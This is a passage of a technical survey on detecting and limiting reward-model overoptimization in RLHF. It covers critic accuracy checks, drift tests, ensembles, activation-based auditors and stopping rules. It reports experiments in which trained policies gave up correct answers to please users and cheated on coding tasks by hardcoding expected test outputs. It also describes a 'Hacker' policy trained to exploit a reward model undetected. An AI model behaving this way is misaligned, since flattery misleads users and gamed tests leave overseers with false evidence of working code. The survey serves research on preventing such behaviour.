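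The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy at telling good responses from middling ones best predicted PPO results, while accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted best-of-N results. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the critic has to rank responses of higher quality. Comparing more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same labeling budget.

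Both studies used the starting policy's outputs, so they don't show how well the check works once optimization is under way. The check also needs several hundred new labels each time it is run. As a policy improves, its outputs may become more alike. If they do, judges disagree more, and the measured accuracy falls even if the critic is no worse.

### Testing for drift

A classifier two-sample test that compares the outputs in the critic's training data with the policy's current outputs can show whether the policy has drifted toward outputs that the critic's data may not cover. Drift can make the critic's errors on initially rare outputs harmful, because the policy may come to produce those outputs more often. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect training, but the longer training runs, the rarer those outputs must be at the start.

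The test doesn't show whether the critic misjudges the new outputs, and any policy that has improved must have drifted. Suppose the critic in Gans's example had been trained on the reference policy's outputs. When the true reward peaks, the best possible classifier could tell the policy's outputs from the training outputs 74% of the time, so the test would easily detect drift. About nine-tenths of the difference between the two sets of outputs comes from the useful shift from B to A, and only a tenth from the increase in C.

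Published uses of this test to monitor reward models seem to be rare. One reason may be that developers already track the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which measures drift directly if the critic's training data came from the reference policy. The test is more useful when the data came from other models or other prompts. A developer can then run it on the prompts alone before any optimization to look for the kind of mismatch that hurt PPO in the experiments by Malik and colleagues. Yu and colleagues use a related method that subtracts a penalty for unusual internal features, but it evaluates outputs one at a time.

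### Disagreement among critics

Critics trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds form an *ensemble*. When two of them rank a pair of outputs differently, at least one must be wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least $d$, the share of pairs on which they disagree, which can be measured without labels. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, their average accuracy is at most 80%.

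Agreement between two critics doesn't guarantee that they are right, because both can make the same mistake. If two critics were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 42% of pairs, and about 16% of their shared verdicts would be wrong. If they disagreed on only 20% of pairs, a quarter of their shared verdicts would be wrong. Critics that agree more often than they would if their errors were independent therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

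To measure how much random seeds matter, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more as a policy trained against one of them.

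A developer has to put the critics on a common scale before comparing their raw scores, because each critic's zero point is arbitrary for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

An ensemble can also supply the reward for optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and others, compared using the average of the members' scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N, the last two showed no over-optimization even when 25% of the labels were flipped, but the plain average did over-optimize at that noise level. With PPO, the last two also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization.

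Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and were less optimistic. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds, but all members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. An ensemble trained on a small dataset will probably share any bias in that dataset, such as a preference for length, so agreement among its members is weak evidence that they are right.

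Much of the later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three output layers and obtained about the same gold reward as with three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs, including averaging the weights of several reward models, and cites a comparison in which small adapters inside the network worked better than separate output layers. However, critics that share most of their weights are likely to share more of their errors, so their disagreement is probably a less reliable warning.

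Comparing critics trained on different data may reveal more. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its caption. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while the scores from two critics meant to predict human preferences had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The score from a third critic, which also measures how well images match their captions, had risen by 6.2%, although this critic predicts human preferences almost as well as the best of the others. Different kinds of critics can therefore disagree because they measure different qualities, so someone still has to look at the images.

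### Signals inside the critic

A critic's internal activations contain more information than its final score. InfoRM, a reward model introduced in 2024, tries to keep only the information relevant to human preferences in its compressed representation of each output. Its *cluster separation index* is the sum of the distances from each cluster of the optimized policy's outputs in this compressed space to the nearest output of the reference policy, weighted by cluster size. A jump in the index is meant to warn of over-optimization. Like a two-sample test, however, the index measures how far the outputs have drifted, not whether the critic scores them incorrectly.

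*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier, the Auditor, to recognize exploitation from the reward model's activations. The Auditor learns to distinguish responses that people preferred from exploits produced by a policy called the Hacker, which learns to get high scores without being detected. A response counts as an exploit only if it outscores the preferred response and differs from the rejected one in an unusual direction in the reward model's internal space. Afterward, a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine.

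They measured how often the trained policies gave up correct answers when a user disagreed, and how often they cheated on coding tasks, for example by hardcoding the outputs that the tests expected. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Gave in to the user | Cheated on code |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO with one reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
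| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on cases where critics disagree | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 36.1% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the disagreement method's weaker results to critics sharing the biases of their training data. The comparison tests InfoRM as a reward model but doesn't test whether its index works as a warning. The Auditor's results are also only indirect evidence of how often it is right about individual responses. The Auditor needs reliable examples of good responses and a reward model whose internal space already separates good responses from bad ones. With only about 1,000 comparisons, that separation may be mostly noise.

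No signal inside a critic can recover information that the critic has discarded. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score. If the critic's internal representations of the two are also the same, no classifier that reads only those representations can tell them apart.

The policy's activations may help reveal an unreliable critic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared eight over-optimized responses with eight normal ones and found clear differences in the policy's internal states. In a case study, the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. Sixteen responses are enough to illustrate the idea but too few to estimate how often such a check would raise false alarms.

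### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a reward model trained on 1,500 human comparisons ranks 112 of 200 held-out pairs correctly, or 56%. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.56 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{200}} = 0.56 \pm 0.069,$$

or 49% to 63%. A fair coin would do at least as well 5.2% of the time, so the reward model narrowly fails a test at the 5% level. This doesn't show that it has learned nothing, since a reward model with a true accuracy of 56% would fail about half the time. The result is about four times as likely at a true accuracy of 56% as at 50%, and no other accuracy makes it more likely.

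The human labels contain mistakes, so the reward model's real accuracy may be higher than measured. If judges pick the better output 77% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, the estimate rises to 61%, with an interval from 48% to 74%. The small dataset is a reason to expect a value in the lower part of that range. At this noise level, 1,500 comparisons are equivalent to about 440 clean ones, far below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

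The developer can run two more checks without collecting new labels. The first is the reward model's accuracy on the 1,500 training comparisons. If it is, for example, 90%, the model has mostly memorized them, and fewer passes through the data might help. The second is how often the longer answer wins in the same 200 held-out pairs. If always picking the longer answer also scores 56%, the reward model may have learned little more than a preference for length.

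An ensemble would add little at this stage, because two critics with 56% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 49% of pairs, and random guessing would give 50%. A drift test is also premature if the training outputs came from the reference policy, which hasn't changed yet.

The next check is to collect about 430 new comparisons between the reference policy's own outputs, on the prompts where the developer plans to use the reward model. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 56%. The new comparisons should be tested separately, because adding them to the first 200 after an inconclusive result would make a false positive more likely.

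Training on them instead would probably raise the reward model's lead over chance only from 6 points to 6.8, assuming the lead grows with the square root of the data. The developer can still add them to the training set after the test. A score above about 54% would show that the reward model beats chance on the outputs it would judge first. If the score is lower, the model's true accuracy against the same human labels is very unlikely to be 60% or more.

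## When should optimization stop, or not start?

A critic that beats chance on the reference policy's outputs may still fail to improve the policy. The most direct check is to optimize the policy a little and test whether it has really improved. If the evidence of improvement is too weak, the developer can keep the reference policy, which by definition does no harm.

### Requiring evidence of improvement

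Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed an algorithm around this fallback. The user chooses a minimum level of performance, usually that of the current policy, and an error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm then returns a policy below the minimum with a probability of at most $\delta$. Its data are recorded attempts at a task, with their rewards:

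1. Put a fifth of the attempts in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average reward.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

The algorithm tests only one candidate policy because a bad policy can pass any test by chance. Testing two on the same data could double the error rate.

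The recorded attempts come from the old policy, so the algorithm multiplies each attempt's reward by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but a few attempts can dominate it. If a new language model made every token of a 100-token answer just 5% more likely, that answer would count 131 times. For text, it is usually more practical to generate new outputs and have judges compare them with the reference policy's. If the new policy wins a share $\hat w$ of $n$ comparisons, a developer who accepts a 5% error rate adopts it only if

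$$\hat w - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat w(1-\hat w)}{n}} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

The new policy has to win about 56% of 200 comparisons to pass. A policy that is slightly better on most prompts and much worse on the rest could do this, so if severe failures matter, judges should rate each output separately instead of comparing outputs.

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound on three tasks, including Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The strictest bound, which assumes nothing about how the estimates are distributed, never approved a change with 50 attempts and needed 900 to approve an improvement. Restricting the candidate to a mixture of the old policy and a new one reduced this to 400, because candidates chosen freely from few attempts tended to look excellent in training and then fail the test. A looser bound,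 based on resampling the data, could approve improvements after as few as 50 attempts. The algorithms approved bad policies less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car, below the 5% allowed, and never on the other two tasks.

### Falling back only where the evidence is weak

A developer can use a new policy for some cases and keep the baseline policy for the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this option for choosing between two treatments for each patient or customer. The algorithm finds the policy with the best estimated outcome and collects others that are nearly as good. Where any two of these policies would choose different treatments, it abstains and leaves the decision to the baseline policy. A bonus for abstaining controls how often it abstains.

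The algorithm produces candidates with several different bonuses and tests them in turn on held-out data. It returns the first one whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero:

$$\hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - z_{1-\delta/k}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}} > 0.$$

Here $\hat V$ is a policy's estimated average outcome, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimated improvement on one example, and $k$ is the number of candidates. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ keeps the overall error rate at $\delta$. With five candidates and $\delta = 5\%$, $z$ rises from 1.64 to 2.33, so the test needs about 60% more examples for the same power.

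In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more examples, the algorithm improved on the baseline more often than the methods of Thomas and colleagues, and by more on average. With 500 or fewer, the simpler method of taking the policy with the best estimated outcome and testing it once did better, so abstention helped least on the smallest datasets. A developer could apply the same idea to best-of-N by using the critic's choice only on prompts where several critics agree, and returning a random draw on the others.

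*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the split-and-test design to language models. Its test limits harm rather than requiring improvement. The method computes an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behavior and returns no solution if the bound is too high.

### What caution costs

Labels reserved for testing can't be used for training. Thomas and colleagues' split would leave only 400 of 2,000 comparisons for training a critic, too few for Gao and colleagues' reward models to learn much. Reward model developers will usually have to reserve a smaller share and accept a weaker test.

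A weak test often rejects real improvements. With 200 comparisons, it would reject a policy with a true win rate of 55% about 60% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 60% about one time in eight. Developers can miss fewer improvements by accepting a higher error rate, $\delta$. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes about 620 comparisons at $\delta = 5\%$ but only about 280 at $\delta = 20\%$. The higher error rate is reasonable if a slightly worse policy would do little damage and be easy to replace.

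### Choosing a stopping point

Once optimization has started, a developer can limit it in several ways.

| Method | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed KL budget | An estimate of where the true reward peaks | The estimate is wrong |
| KL penalty | A suitable penalty strength | The penalty is too weak, or blocks useful changes |
| Geometric rule | An upper limit on the critic's error | It gives up real gains |
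| Periodic evaluation | True rewards or new labels at every check | Noise hides a decline or imitates one |

A *KL budget* needs no labels during training, but the right budget depends on the critic, including how much data it had. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning implies that it's safer to set the budget too low than too high. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for $c$ times the number of steps needed to reach the peak therefore keeps a share $c(1 - \log c)$ of the peak gain. Stopping at half that number keeps 85% of the gain, training for twice that number keeps only 61%, and training for about 2.7 times that number leaves no gain.

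A *KL penalty* makes training settle at a certain distance from the initial model without anyone halting it. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty affected the gold score just as stopping early would. But it also raised the critic's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

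*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trained Llama 2 7B and stopped the run when a detector found signs of reward hacking. On two sets of prompts, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting the policy throughout training, even while the critic is still reliable.

### A geometric stopping rule

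*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping point from an upper limit on the critic's error. The paper describes a policy by a vector $\eta$, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. If a vector $R$ lists the reward for each action in each state, the policy's expected total reward is $\eta \cdot R$. The critic's reward and the true reward are both vectors in the same space, and the angle $\theta$ between them, leaving out differences that no change of policy could affect, measures how wrong the critic is.

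Suppose a training step changes the policy by $\Delta\eta$, at an angle $\varphi$ to the critic's direction. The true reward's direction may be another $\theta$ away, so the true reward could fall if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°. This is equivalent to $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, so the rule is to stop when

$$\frac{\Delta\eta \cdot R}{\lVert\Delta\eta\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert} < \sin\theta.$$

The left side is the rate at which the critic's reward rises, as a share of the fastest possible rate. It starts at 1 if the policy moves straight in the critic's direction. It falls when the policy reaches a limit, such as when an action's probability is already zero, and has to turn. With an error of 10°, training can continue until the rate drops to 17%, and with an error of 30°, until it drops to 50%. With an error of 80°, training has to stop when the rate drops below 98%, which happens almost immediately.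 The classifier with 53.5% accuracy in the earlier example of two normal distributions had an error of about 80°.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that, if the rate only falls during training, this stopping point gives the best worst-case true reward of any point in the run. They tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and random networks of states. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most of the others would still rise.

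The guarantee depends on $\theta$. Overestimating it only makes training stop early, but underestimating it can do as much harm as having no rule. A developer might estimate $\theta$ from the amount of training data or from a sample of true rewards. But a language model has an enormous number of possible states, and estimating $\eta$ from samples would take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

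### Checking quality during training

Periodic evaluation measures the true reward directly. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version for cloud platforms that run many customers' training jobs. The platform scores each job on a benchmark at regular intervals, ends the job after two consecutive declines, and keeps the best saved version.

The tests of EvalStop used simulated workloads of 200 jobs, 80% of which trained a policy against a reward model. In 60% of those runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising.

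| Stopping rule | Over-optimized runs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| 65% of the way through every reward-model run | 100% | 64.5% |

The healthy runs include other kinds of fine-tuning, whose scores never peaked and then fell. Among healthy runs with a reward model, the false-alarm rate works out to about 2.3%.

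EvalStop saved more computation when it checked more often. It avoided 24.1% of the planned GPU time with a check after every 5% of training, compared with 9.9% for checks every 15% and 0.7% for checks every 30%. At 30% intervals, training is nearly over before two declines can occur.

These savings assume a cheap automatic benchmark. If the score were a win rate from human judges, its noise would depend on the number of labels at each check. The second column below converts the simulated noise into labels on that assumption:

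| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent labels per check | Over-optimized runs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

With 100 labels per check, checking every 5% of a run would take about 2,000 labels, which could be as many as the critic had for training. Checking every 15% would take about 600.

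The false-alarm rates also depend on the shape of the simulated curves. If quality has leveled off, three successive scores are in decreasing order one time in six by chance. The rule would then stop the run about half the time over six checks and 97% of the time over 20. Stopping a run that has leveled off does no harm, but a run that is still improving slowly would look much the same. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing validation is a test on logs from real training runs.

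### Why repeated checks become optimistic

A developer who checks many versions of a policy and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to overestimate how good it is. Suppose ten versions are all as good as the reference policy, and the developer tests each with 200 comparisons. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The highest-scoring version would therefore appear to win 55.4% of the time. The real bias is usually smaller because versions from the same run make similar errors on the same prompts.

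The risk of approving a bad policy also accumulates with each round of testing. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to $k\delta$. For ten rounds with $\delta = 5\%$, the limit is 50% instead of 10%.

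Dividing $\delta$ by the number of tests corrects for multiple testing only if the test results don't influence which policies the developer tests. Sawarni and colleagues meet this condition by learning all their candidate policies from the training data. A developer who looks at the scores, adjusts the training and tests again on the same examples gradually fits the policy to the test set.

Human comparisons limit this problem, because a judgment of one version's answer doesn't apply to the next version's answer. Reuse is more tempting when a program or another model grades the outputs. It's also tempting with best-of-N, since a single pool of graded outputs can score any critic at any N without more grading. Choosing the N that scores best on that pool makes its result look better than it will be on new prompts.

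The cleanest correction is to use fresh examples for every test. Another, which needs fewer examples, is to keep two sets. The first can be used as often as needed to choose a version, and the second is used only once, to compare that version with the reference policy. If the chosen version fails, the next attempt needs new labels. Thomas and colleagues instead kept their old test data and added to them each round, because they expected the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh the small bias. Their error rates stayed below 0.6%, but their tests were very conservative to begin with, which left room for some bias.

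### Another test or another round of training?

New labels on the current policy's outputs can also be used for another round of critic training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each round adds its comparisons to all the earlier ones and favors reward models under which some policy would do very well. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it makes sense because the next round of labels can show that a reward was too high.

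*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares ways of running four rounds of iterated RLHF, each of which added preferences on 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, the critics had 70 million and 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model served as the judge.

Training a new critic on the data from all rounds worked best. The first policy, whose critic had data from only one round, had a gold score that fell below zero after about 200 nats. Policies from the fourth round stayed above zero even when their critic trained only on the latest 1,000 preferences, so newer data helped without a larger training set. But the experiment doesn't show whether 4,000 preferences collected at the start would have worked as well as four rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after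 the fourth.

Restarting each round of optimization from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a better critic, partly because their outputs had become less varied. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold score never rose above zero. A developer who detects over-optimization should therefore go back to the reference policy, or at least to a version from before the decline.

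New labels seem to be more useful when they go through a critic. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from new comparisons, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than training on a fixed dataset but worse than their main method. *AERO* (2026) requests true labels only for pairs on which an ensemble of critics disagrees, and the ensemble labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the critics train only on the true ones, because learning from their own judgments would gradually corrupt them. Extra rounds can't correct a mistake that the critics share, and Wang and colleagues warn that policies and critics that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

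The value of retraining a critic depends on how much data it already has. If its lead over chance grows with the square root of the data, 600 more comparisons would increase that lead by 41% for a critic trained on 600, but only by 3% for one trained on 10,000. If the 600 new comparisons were used for testing instead, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate, however much data the critic had. Early labels are therefore usually more useful for training and later ones for testing, unless the policy has started producing outputs that the critic's data don't cover.

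The developer can use most batches of comparisons between the current policy's outputs and the reference policy's twice, first to test whether the policy has improved and then to train the critic, as long as the next test uses new comparisons. The developer should use the last batch before release only for testing, because no later round will check a policy trained on it.
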